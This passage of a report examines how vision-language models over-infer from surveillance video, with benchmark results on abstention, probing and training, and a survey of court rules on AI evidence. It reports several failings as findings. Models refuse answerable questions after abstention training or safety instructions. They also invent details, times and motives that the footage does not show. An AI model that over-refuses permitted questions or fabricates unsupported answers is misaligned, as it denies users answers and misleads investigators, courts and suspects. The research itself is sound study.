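| Unanswerable | Three options | 6.3% | 15.7% | 78.0% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a definite answer to almost half of the questions the video could not answer. On the guessable questions, its answer fitted the visible clue 85.5 percent of the time, but it nearly always stated the answer as fact. When the prompt offered the other options, the share of guessable questions that got a hedged guess in line with the clue rose from 3.3 to 49.8 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 97.7 to 92.4 percent.

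The model's wording also became a useful guide to its accuracy. With three options, 92.3 percent of its definite answers were correct, compared with 65.5 percent of its guesses. But about a quarter of the guesses (99 of 377) were on unanswerable questions, where the clip contained no relevant clue. An investigator who reads "probably" should still ask what the guess is based on.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the type of response reveals about the evidence behind it:

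evidence sensitivity = 100 × I(L; R) / H(L)

L is the question's label and R is the type of response. H(L) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the response, and I(L; R) is how much of that uncertainty the response removes. A model gets 100 if its choice of answer, guess or refusal always identifies the label, and 0 if it responds the same way to every kind of question. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 18.2 with the plain prompt and 44.9 with three options. On ClueProbe, a model that can only answer or refuse cannot score above 61.6, even if it never makes a mistake, because it has no separate response for partial evidence.

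### Using the evidence without judging whether it is enough

Zhang and colleagues found little evidence that the models gave unsupported answers because they misperceived the clips. Without the video, the ten models' accuracy on answerable questions fell from 83–98 percent to 24–42 percent, so their answers had depended on what the clips showed. GPT-6.1 Terra accepted correct suggestions, such as "Is it a guitar?", 98.5 percent of the time and wrong ones 2 percent.

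The models did much worse at judging whether they had enough evidence. On average, they gave an answer that fitted the clue on 76.8 percent of guessable questions, but with the plain prompt they presented it as a guess on only 1.1 percent.

The models also refused to answer more often when a video was obviously faulty than when an ordinary video lacked the answer. With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 73 percent of questions about a blank clip but only 40 percent of a sample of unanswerable questions about real clips. A buyer who tests a surveillance product with blank or mismatched footage could therefore greatly overrate it, because real footage usually shows a normal scene with one fact missing, like the shop clip without the till.

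Most of the open models in the test had particular trouble with questions about events before or after the clip. With all three options available, InternVL3.5-8B refused 56 percent of the unanswerable questions about details too small or blurred to make out, but only 13.6 percent of those about another time. The frames contain even less evidence for questions about another time, since a blurred label is at least visible but nothing shows that somebody paid ten minutes earlier.

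#### Motives and leading questions

ClueProbe comes closest to testing claims about intent with its "why" questions. In one clip, a woman stands by a stove with her arms crossed, and nothing shows why. With the plain prompt, eight of the ten models gave a reason anyway, such as waiting for the food or supervising the person with the camera.

All ten models refused unanswerable "why" questions less often than other unanswerable questions from the same collection of videos. GPT-6.1 Terra refused 66.7 percent of the "why" questions and 78 percent of the others. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B refused 27 and 80 percent. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 75 unanswerable "why" questions, but a gap as large as Qwen's is unlikely to be due to chance.

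Questions that assume something false caused another problem. Zhang and colleagues asked what happened "after the lamp goes out" in clips where no lamp went out. GPT-6.1 Terra accepted the false assumption in 46.7 percent of such cases, and giving it the option to guess or refuse made almost no difference (46.2 percent). Telling the models that the video clearly showed the answer did not make them noticeably more likely to answer.

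An investigator should therefore ask what happened to the box before asking "Why did he hide it?"

### Signals of missing evidence inside the models

Some models have internal information about missing evidence that their answers do not reflect. Pramono and colleagues looked for it with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probe to separate answerable from unanswerable cases in one group of TRAPSBench pairs, then tested it on another. Only success on a different group is convincing, because within a single group a probe could succeed just by detecting the wall.

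They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the best result was 0.91 and the worst was 0.57. On average, the probe did nearly as well when the researchers kept only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway.

The researchers then calculated the average difference in internal activity between unanswerable and answerable cases and added it to Qwen3-VL-8B's activity while the model was writing. With a prompt that permitted "I don't know", this raised abstention on answerable questions from 11 to 54 percent. Without that permission, abstention rose only from 0 to 1 percent. The signal can affect what this model writes, but the prompt largely determines whether it does. Adding the signal is not a remedy by itself, because all the extra refusals were on questions that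 the video did answer. In another model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, the signal worked with either prompt.

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied a related signal in real videos. They used questions with timestamps marking when the evidence for the answer appears, and showed models stretches of video with or without that evidence. A probe could distinguish the two in all seven models compared on the same clips, with an AUROC between 0.733 and 0.905.

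The most persuasive test paired the same frames with two different questions. The frames contained the evidence needed to answer only one of them, so a probe that reacted only to brightness, movement or elapsed time could do no better than chance. Changing the question reversed the probe's prediction in 66.1 percent of pairs. When the model answered wrongly, the probe could still distinguish questions with evidence from those without it (AUROC 0.722).

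These models seldom use the signal. When the evidence had not yet appeared, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the option "there is not enough evidence yet" 9.7 percent of the time, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose it 0.3 percent of the time.

A developer could use such a probe to hold back an answer, but it would need adjusting for each new source of footage. Ben-Ami and colleagues applied one to an unfamiliar collection of videos. It still ranked cases fairly well, but with the old cut-off it classified 99.3 percent of them as having enough evidence, and only 13.8 percent of its verdicts were right. Setting a new cut-off with eight of the new videos raised accuracy to 86.5 percent, though a program that always reported too little evidence would have done about as well.

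The method also assumes that someone can mark when the evidence appears. That is possible for an object's colour, but there may be no such moment for a motive. Ben-Ami and colleagues warn that a reliable signal that the evidence has arrived would also let a surveillance camera system detect when it has captured what it was set up to find.

### What an explicit instruction achieves

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. Pramono and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt asking the model to say "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient. On the pairs with a wall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to a low reasoning budget, then abstained on 88.9 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 21.9 percent. The drawbacks were small by comparison, as its accuracy fell from 82 to 79 percent and its false abstentions rose from 3.5 to 7.4 percent.

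In other models, the instruction caused more false abstentions or improved abstention less. Across the whole benchmark, it raised the abstention recall of the small model Gemma 4 E4B from 43 to 76 percent, but also raised its false abstentions from about 3 to 26 percent. GPT-5 Mini still abstained on only 34 percent of the unanswerable questions. Operators who add such an instruction therefore have to check its effect on the model they use.

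Without the instruction, the models' unsupported answers could be convincing. Nearly all of those Pramono and colleagues classified contained invented visual details, and some included exact times. In one video, a wall completely hid an object's movement, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the object entered from the right at 1.0 seconds, hit a wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back. In a police report, exact times like these could make an invented event look as if someone had checked it, which is the risk Mustafa and Husain warned about.

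### Training with unanswerable questions

A user can forget an instruction or delete it, so developers have also tried to train abstention into the model. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, built a dataset called UVQA for this purpose. They took videos with written descriptions and changed an object, a relationship or an attribute in each description. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a question that fitted the altered description but not the video, and explained why it was unanswerable. For example, a question about a cat's breed is unanswerable if the video contains no cat.

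The researchers trained three older video models on 30,000 of these questions and 30,000 ordinary ones, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a model answer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two answers. Two of the measures they used compare each model before and after training:

- Discretion is the share of unanswerable questions that the model used to answer and now declines.
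- Excessive refusal is the share of answerable questions that it used to get right and now refuses.

| Model | Training | Discretion | Excessive refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | Fine-tuning | 66% | 50% |
| Video-LLaVA | DPO | 59% | 14% |
| VideoChat2 | Fine-tuning | 85% | 25% |
| VideoChat2 | DPO | 71% | 9% |
| VLM-RLAIF | Fine-tuning | 67% | 10% |
| VLM-RLAIF | DPO | 64% | 8% |

After fine-tuning, Video-LLaVA refused half of the questions it had previously answered correctly. DPO reduced this to 14 percent and lowered discretion by only seven points, which is a better trade-off. The trained models were still right on only about half of the combined set of answerable and unanswerable questions, up from about a quarter.

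Yoon and colleagues also tried a method without training, in which the model first answers simple questions such as "Is there a cat in the video?" This did better than the untrained model but worse than training, and it took about six times as much computation to evaluate. It would suit a question like "What colour was his gun?", because the model would first have to answer "Is a gun visible?" It would help less with "Did he pay?" in the shop clip, where everything the question mentions could be real but the camera didn't record the answer.

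### Training a model to guess or to refuse

Most training of this kind teaches a model to choose between answering and refusing. Zhang and colleagues compared that approach with one that also teaches the model to guess. They wrote 546 new training questions, 147 of them guessable, and trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B. For the guessable questions, one copy learned to reply "Cannot be determined from the video", and the other learned to reply "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue. The training was otherwise identical and left the image-processing part of both copies unchanged.

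The researchers trained a third copy to guess, using both the plain prompt and the three-option prompt. The table gives results for the three-option prompt.

| Version | Correct on answerable | Refused answerable | Appropriate guess on guessable | Refused guessable | Refused unanswerable | Refused unanswerable "why" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 51.3% | 86.8% | 70.7% |
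| Trained to refuse | 79.9% | 15.7% | 0% | 91.6% | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Trained to guess | 84.4% | 2.1% | 40.4% | 30.8% | 87.3% | 41.3% |
| Trained to guess, both prompts | 88.0% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 17.5% | 80.2% | 42.7% |

Training the model to refuse nearly eliminated unsupported answers, but the model then refused 92 percent of the guessable questions and almost 16 percent of those that the video fully answered. Training it to guess raised appropriate guesses from 1.6 to 40.4 percent without increasing refusals of answerable questions. This training used only 147 examples and did not improve the model's vision, which supports the view that the model had lacked practice in expressing partial evidence. The guessing also carried over to first-person video, although the training clips all came from fixed cameras in homes.

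The last column shows a risk of using this method on surveillance footage. After training to guess, the model refused 41.3 percent of the unanswerable "why" questions (about 31 of 75), down from 70.7 percent (about 53). The overall refusal rate for unanswerable questions barely moved, so it doesn't reveal this drop. One possible reason for the drop is that "Probably X, because C" is a natural way to answer a "why" question, so the training may have taught the model a convenient format for speculating about motives.

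Training the model to guess also made it more suggestible. When an unanswerable question contained a wrong suggestion, the original model adopted it 28 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model trained to guess and 46 percent for the one trained with both prompts. The trained models usually hedged, and they stated the wrong suggestion as fact only 5 to 7 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the original. But if a detective asks "Was that a knife?" and the model replies "probably", the detective may think the footage has confirmed the suspicion.

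The model trained to guess was tested on 300 questions from another dataset about what a person at home would do next. It guessed 73.7 percent of the time, and about a third of those guesses were right. Systems that try to predict theft from a shopper's movements face a similar task, but a wrong guess has worse consequences for the person.

Training with both prompts made the model much more likely to abstain when a user simply asked for a brief answer. The original model refused 10.6 percent of the unanswerable questions under that prompt, while the version trained with both prompts refused 88.7 percent and guessed appropriately on 37.9 percent of the guessable ones. This matters because abstention that depends on a carefully worded prompt gives little protection when a user is in a hurry. But when it had three options, the version trained with both prompts refused only 63.5 percent of questions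 about blank videos, compared with 99.5 percent for the original.

### The cost of refusing too much

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) illustrates how much information strict caution can discard. It describes a test with 1,440 claims that an object was present in an image, half of them true. When no more than 5 percent of its assertions could be false, the system could assert only 18 percent of the claims, or about 259. About 246 of those would be true, so the system withheld about two-thirds of the 720 true claims. With a limit of 20 percent, it could assert 40 percent of the claims and withheld a little over a third of the true ones. A second look at the image separated true from false claims somewhat better, but it can't reveal what was outside the frame.

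Withholding a guess can also hurt an innocent person. At Kenwood High School, "probably a snack bag" would have been more useful to the principal than "the object cannot be determined", which leaves open the possibility of a gun. A defendant might need the software to mention that the scrap of white paper in his hand was probably a receipt.

A model may refuse for policy or technical reasons even when it has enough evidence to answer. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that safety instructions can make VLMs withhold answers that the image supports. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with refusal, the models gave many of those answers, while invented answers increased comparatively little. In *Steering to Say No* (2026), a method for making models decline certain topics also blocked permitted questions unless the researchers explicitly separated the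 two. A user who sees only "I can't answer that" can't tell whether the reason is company policy or a gap in the footage.

In a rough comparison based on ClueProbe's figures, the model trained to guess made about 40 appropriate guesses per 100 guessable questions, while the model trained to refuse made none. Per 100 unanswerable questions, the first model gave 13 unsupported answers or guesses and the second gave about 1. If the question is what somebody put in a bag, 40 useful guesses may well justify 12 extra mistakes, especially if the model names its clue and a person can check it.

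Training a model to guess is much harder to defend for unanswerable "why" questions. The model trained to guess gave an unsupported reason or guess for about 59 in every 100 of these questions, compared with about 4 for the model trained to refuse. A false motive can do far more damage than a wrong guess about an object, and it is harder to check. These results support allowing graded guesses about objects and movements, with a much stricter rule for motives.

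A strict rule can still allow some statements about purpose. A torn-off security tag might qualify as the verifiable clue that ClueProbe requires for a guess. A hood or a glance at the exit would not, because many customers wear hoods or look for the exit.

### From household clips to crime footage

None of these tests included footage of crimes or questions about guilt, so a model could do well on all of them and still call the figure in the shop clip a thief. ClueProbe's videos show household activities and everyday tasks and last between 3 and 60 seconds. TRAPSBench uses simulated balls, dice and ramps, while UVQA and the study by Ben-Ami and colleagues use general video collections.

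Simulated scenes have one event and a known outcome. Surveillance footage is often harder to interpret, and the person asking about it may already suspect someone. If a model invents a collision behind a wall in a simulator, there is little reason to trust its account of a struggle behind a parked van.

The right response is also much harder to determine for real footage than in a simulator, where the researchers know exactly which fact the video hides. Two careful annotators watching a possible theft might disagree about whether a torn tag makes intent guessable. A label such as "guessable" also means little unless someone specifies what the guess is for, because the amount of evidence that justifies checking the till records does not justify an arrest.

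A police force also can't assume that a model trained to abstain will still do so on new footage. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention training carried over poorly to other subjects and later fine-tuning eroded it. ClueProbe's successful transfer was between two collections of everyday activities, which differ much less than kitchen footage and footage from a shop's ceiling camera. If a company fine-tunes a cautious model on clips labelled "shoplifting" and "robbery", it could undo that caution.

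## What courts require before such a conclusion counts as evidence

Suppose a model that no longer qualifies its conclusions processes the shop clip and outputs, "The man in the video intended to steal." To present that sentence to a jury, a prosecutor must first satisfy the rules on admissibility, which govern what evidence a court allows at trial. US federal courts use the Federal Rules of Evidence. Most states have similar rules, although some still use an older test for expert testimony.

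### Authentication and lay opinion

Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. The shop's manager could meet this standard for the clip by explaining where the camera hangs, how the recorder stores files and who made the copy. The judge does not have to believe that the clip is genuine.

The model's sentence could be authenticated almost as easily. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a program produced a particular output. That would show that the sentence came from the model, but not that it is accurate. Rule 901(b)(9) refers to evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, points out that the threshold for authenticity is still much lower than the one for reliability. A court could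 therefore exclude an authentic output as unreliable.

The prosecutor might instead ask a detective to tell the jury what the video shows. Under Rule 701, a witness who is not an expert may give an opinion only if it rests on the witness's own perception, helps the jury and does not depend on specialised knowledge. In *United States v. LaPierre* (1993), a federal appeals court held that an officer should not have identified a bank robber from surveillance photographs, because he knew the defendant's face only from other pictures. In *United States v. Beck* (2005), the same court accepted an identification by a probation officer who had met the defendant several times, and so could tell jurors something about his appearance that they could not see for themselves.

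Like the officer in *LaPierre*, a face search program has only compared pictures. A detective who read the model's sentence aloud would also be giving an opinion that was not his own, and he probably could not explain how the software reached it. Courts often let an eyewitness say that somebody looked nervous, as shorthand for details that are hard to list separately. A shop assistant who stood in the aisle might be allowed to say that about the figure in the clip, but somebody who has seen only the blurred recording has far fewer details to rely on.

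### Expert reliability

Rule 702 covers expert testimony. Since a 2023 amendment, its text has required the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider:

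- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed it in publications
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

The prosecutor would struggle to give an error rate for the model's conclusions about intent because, as explained earlier, that rate is hard to measure. An expert might testify that the model recognised objects correctly in 95 percent of test clips, but that figure doesn't measure how often it is right about intent.

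The camera never covered the till, so the facts would be insufficient even with an excellent error rate. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to reject an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, which is close to a legal definition of over-inference. The test applies to each conclusion separately, so a judge could admit an expert's opinion that the figure carried a box out and exclude the same expert's opinion about why.

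### Intent and unfair prejudice

In criminal cases, Rule 704(b) also bars an expert from stating an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defence. Theft requires intent, so an expert could not tell the jury that the defendant intended to steal, however reliable the method.

*Diaz v. United States* (2024) shows how narrow this prohibition is. Border officers found more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine in Delilah Diaz's car, and she said she did not know it was there. A federal agent testified that most couriers know they are carrying drugs. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Rule 704(b) allowed this testimony because the agent had described couriers in general and given no opinion about Diaz herself. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that prosecutors could now have an expert describe what "most" people like the defendant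 think, then urge the jury to find that the defendant is like most people.

After *Diaz*, an expert on shoplifting might be allowed to testify that most people who tear off a security tag and walk out intend to steal. Under Rule 702, the expert would still need data to support "most." The shop clip shows no torn tag, and the made-up numbers used earlier put the probability of theft at about 27 percent, so "most" would be false in that case.

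Rule 704(b) also refers only to "an expert witness", which a program is not. A court would probably not let a prosecutor avoid the rule by presenting the forbidden opinion as a program's output, since the rule reserves these questions for the judge or jury. But it was written for human witnesses, so a defence lawyer would have to argue that it covers a program's output too.

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as evidence. The model's conclusion about a clip has little value, because jurors can watch the clip themselves. Some jurors may treat the conclusion as neutral because they assume a computer has no reason to be biased. The clip itself would normally pass Rule 403, so if the judge excluded the conclusion, the prosecution would lose only an opinion it could not support.

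### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion, but it applies less clearly when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee gives the example of face recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The Committee proposed a new Rule 707 to address such cases.

In November 2024, Judge Richard Sullivan said there might be no witness who could explain how a machine learns, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. The lack of such a witness would prevent a traditional *Daubert* analysis, he said, though he did not think it made the machine unreliable.

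The draft rule published for comment in August 2025 required machine-generated evidence to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if a party offered it without an expert and the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person. It exempted simple scientific instruments. In May 2026, the committee rewrote the draft to cover the products of artificial intelligence instead of "machine-generated" evidence.

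| Part of the revised draft | Content | Applied to "the man in the video intended to steal" |
|---|---|---|
| (a) General rules | The party offering the output must establish the four conditions of Rule 702 | The clip does not show whether he paid, so the facts are insufficient |
| (b) Establishing admissibility | An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the output; other proof may suffice in exceptional circumstances | The prosecution would need tests on clips where the person's intent is known |
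| (c) Notice | The other side must get reasonable notice | The defence would have time to examine the model |
| (d) Judicial notice | The rule does not cover facts that a court may accept without proof | No effect, since his intent is in dispute |
| (e) Definition | AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people | A party might argue that a statement about a past motive is none of these |

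In the accompanying note, the committee suggests that judges consider whether the training data represents the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. It also suggests they consider whether the system keeps records that allow others to reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators have had access, and whether the other side has received enough information. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result. An expert can overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and showing through validation studies that it has a low error rate. Without that exception, the rule might exclude results from most neural networks.

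The draft rule may not cover simple descriptions, because it applies only when a human would need to be an expert to give the same evidence. Any viewer might say "A person puts a box in a bag," so the same statement from a model could fall outside the rule, even though models also get visible events wrong. A judge would then have to rely on the other rules and on the jury's ability to watch the video.

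#### Comments for and against

In June 2025, the Standing Committee, which supervises the committees that draft federal court rules, voted to publish the draft AI evidence rule. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the Advisory Committee, said he did not know whether the rule should ultimately be approved.

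The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules then received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association supported acting now because they believed parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Critics of Rule 707 objected to both the need for it and its wording. LexVisio (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant because the rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that "machine-generated" could cover an ordinary computer printout. *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) also warns that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. That could happen if lawyers saw the rule as permission to replace an expert with a program. The revised draft answers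 some of this criticism by normally requiring an expert.

Commenters also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert. Some wanted to require an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. At a hearing on 15 January 2026, one witness urged the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules to write separate standards for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt language written for human experts. The committee preferred to keep the conditions of Rule 702. Under separate standards, judges would have applied one set of rules to a program when an expert testified and another set to the same program when none did.

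#### The decisions of 2026

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It agreed that the revised draft would need another round of public comment, but first wanted specialists in technology and law to examine it at the autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. The draft went to the Standing Committee's meeting of 3 and 4 June for information only.

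Before the autumn meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raised a problem that better admissibility standards would not solve. Once a judge admits AI output, the other side may have no expert to cross-examine. A lawyer can ask a detective which movement convinced him that the man meant to steal. The lawyer could put the same question to a vision-language model, but the reply would be new text that might not describe how the model produced its first answer.

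The committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated recordings. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. The panel considered a separate draft, Rule 901(c). A party alleging that AI had fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of the fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers items that generative AI has fabricated "in whole or in part", so it might also apply to a sharpened face with invented details.

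It is unclear whether the October meeting brought Rule 707 closer to adoption. Law360's undated article *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

### The argument that existing rules suffice

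According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department believes that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that Rule 707 addresses a speculative future need. The sentence about the man in the video supports this argument, because a judge could exclude it under Rule 702 for lack of data or under Rule 403 as misleading, and Rule 704(b) would prevent an expert from endorsing it. A new rule can also cause harm if judges and lawyers spend years arguing over what counts as artificial intelligence.

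The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reported in May 2026 that a few commenters on the rule also argued there was no problem to address yet and the committee should wait to see how AI develops. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 respondents reported that a recording had been challenged as a deepfake. But the judges were not asked how often AI had misinterpreted genuine footage, and a judge may not notice that a detective's confident description came from a program.

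The existing rules work best when everyone knows that AI produced the conclusion and the judge holds a hearing on it. They offer less protection when a witness presents the output as a routine computer record. Rule 707 would help there by requiring notice and clarifying who must prove reliability. The benefit would be modest, and a judge who already applies Rule 702 strictly would not have to rule differently on the conclusion.

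### Rulings on AI-processed evidence and face searches

Judges have already handled some of these problems without a new rule. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a man charged with three murders claimed self-defence and wanted jurors to see a phone video of the shooting that an expert had enhanced with AI. A prosecution expert found that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. The judge excluded the enhanced video, partly because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and warned that admitting it could confuse the jury and lead to a trial within a trial.

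The ruling was sensible because enhancement programs invent detail. It also shows that strict standards can work against defendants. Washington uses the older *Frye* test, which asks whether specialists generally accept a method, but the lack of validation would have been a problem under *Daubert* too.

*Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, is more relevant to chatbots. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his financial calculations but could not remember what he had typed. When the judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers, he got three different answers. He ruled that a lawyer must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that the court should hold a hearing on its reliability. The sums differed by less than one percent, but a change from "puts" to "conceals" in a vision-language model's answer could change the meaning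 of a video.

#### Disclosure of face-search details

Courts have disagreed about what a defendant may learn about a face search. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), undercover police in Jacksonville had photographed a man selling crack cocaine, and an analyst found Willie Lynch by searching a police database. Lynch argued that prosecutors should have given him the other candidates' photographs. A Florida appeals court upheld his conviction because he could not show that the photographs would have changed the result. The jurors had themselves compared the seller's picture with Lynch.

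Under that reasoning, the defendant has to show that the other candidates looked like the culprit without having seen their pictures. Comparing the seller with Lynch in court also does not show how many other people would have looked just as much like the seller.

In *New Jersey v. Arteaga* (2023), an appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about a facial recognition search, including the software's error rates, the original and edited pictures, the list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications. After an armed robbery, New Jersey investigators had found no match in their own search, so they sent surveillance images to New York police, who named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from photographs. The court reasoned that he needed the information to challenge the reliability of the identification and the police investigation.

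A candidate list could be valuable evidence. If the second candidate lived near the shop and had a similar score, the defence could ask why police had not investigated him. The software's error rates and the size of the database would be just as useful.

Some judges regard face searches as investigative tools whose results jurors should not hear. In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a Manhattan judge took that view and compared them with other techniques that help police find suspects but do not produce admissible results. Excluding the results keeps a misleading score from the jury, but it can also prevent jurors from learning that a line-up began with a search for lookalikes, unless the defence learns about the search and tells them.

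#### Recent deepfake disputes

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes two other rulings in its May 2026 minutes. A New York appeals court excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake, and a dissenting judge complained that the court was making parties prove every recording genuine. A federal court in Virginia, by contrast, accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Draft Rule 901(c) would address both problems by requiring stronger proof of authenticity, but only after a party presents evidence of fabrication.

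Neither ruling helps much when the recording is genuine but the interpretation is wrong. Even if the shop proved that its file had never been altered, the conclusion that the man intended to steal would be just as weak.

### England and Australia

English courts allow more opinion evidence about who appears in footage. In *Attorney General's Reference No. 2 of 2002*, the Court of Appeal accepted identification by jurors comparing a clear image with the defendant, by someone who knows him, and by a qualified face-comparison expert. It also accepted identification by a witness who had never met him but had acquired special knowledge of the images by studying them at length. The officer in *LaPierre* might have qualified in England if he had studied the photographs for long enough.

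*R v Atkins* (2009) concerned experts who compare faces without statistics on how common particular features are. The Court of Appeal allowed such an expert to rate the strength of the evidence on a verbal scale from "no support" to "powerful support". The jury must understand that the scale reflects experience and has no statistical basis. Jurors therefore get a skilled examiner's judgment, but they cannot tell how often "powerful support" has proved wrong. A program's use of the same words would be harder to defend, because a program has no professional experience and its developers could have measured its error rate.

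An English court would probably exclude the sentence about intent for a simpler reason. In *R v Turner* (1975), the Court of Appeal held that expert opinion is unnecessary when jurors can form their own conclusions, and it left the jury to judge how ordinary people think and react.

English law also presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that it was. People criticized the presumption after the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of branch managers partly on figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. A defendant without access to a system's records may be unable to produce the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the rule.

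Reform could help with software faults, but over-inference can happen without one. A face search that returns 20 innocent people from a database of 20 million may be working as designed, so proof that the computer worked properly would not show that any of them was the culprit.

Australia's highest court has been stricter about experts who interpret images. In *Honeysett v The Queen* (2014), an anatomy professor compared Anthony Honeysett with a robber on CCTV whose head and face were covered, and described similarities in build, head shape and posture. Australian law requires expert opinion to be based wholly or substantially on specialised knowledge. The High Court held that the professor's opinion was not, because it rested on his subjective impression of the images. It concluded that his testimony gave the prosecution case an unwarranted appearance of science, and it ordered a new trial.

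The professor was an expert in anatomy, but that did not enable him to identify a covered person in poor footage. The same problem arises if a vendor relies on a vision-language model's general test scores. Earlier, in *Smith v The Queen* (2001), the court excluded identification evidence from two police officers because they were in no better position than the jury to recognise a man in bank photographs. Australian prosecutors would therefore have trouble offering a program's conclusion either as expert opinion or as ordinary recognition.

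### Arrests and warrants

These rules mainly protect people at trial, whereas police use face matches mostly to find and arrest suspects. Federal Rule 1101(d) exempts grand juries, warrant applications, preliminary hearings and bail decisions from almost all the rules of evidence. A judge can therefore sign an arrest warrant that relies on a match that would be inadmissible at trial.

A warrant requires probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a search-warrant case, the Supreme Court described this as a "fair probability", and it has declined to set a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men, and nobody admitted owning it. The Court held that the police had probable cause to arrest one of the passengers. Some read this as accepting a one-in-three chance, although the Court reasoned that the men might have been involved together.

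The 2.2 percent chance from the earlier search of 20 million faces would fall far short of either description, but the 69 percent chance from the local database might be enough. A judge who reads only "93% match" in an officer's application cannot tell these cases apart, and the suspect is not there to ask how many faces the software compared.

A defendant can challenge a warrant afterwards. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a court must disregard false statements that an officer made knowingly or recklessly, then ask whether the rest of the application still shows probable cause. Lower courts apply similar reasoning to important omissions. If the allegations in Robert Dillon's lawsuit are true, his distant home and the manager's remark about a regular customer could matter under this test. But he had already spent a night in jail before a court could consider them.

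Police can also use a face search to choose a suspect for a photo line-up and then tell the judge mainly about the witness's identification. Courts exclude an identification if the police procedure was unnecessarily suggestive and the identification is unreliable. But a line-up built around a lookalike may seem fair to a judge who does not know about the search.

Courts rarely examine face matches at trial, partly because few cases get that far. In fiscal year 2022, about 2 percent of federal criminal defendants went to trial and about 90 percent pleaded guilty, according to the Pew Research Center. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Angela Lipps and Dillon, so no trial judge had to decide whether the face matches were reliable. When a case does reach trial, prosecutors usually rely on other evidence, such as a witness, and leave the match out. Trial rulings therefore reveal little about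 the searches that led to wrongful arrests.

Fabricated evidence can cause the same trouble. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which false audiovisual material from an informant led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed. The docket contains no ruling on whether the material was authentic, and nobody has established that AI produced it.

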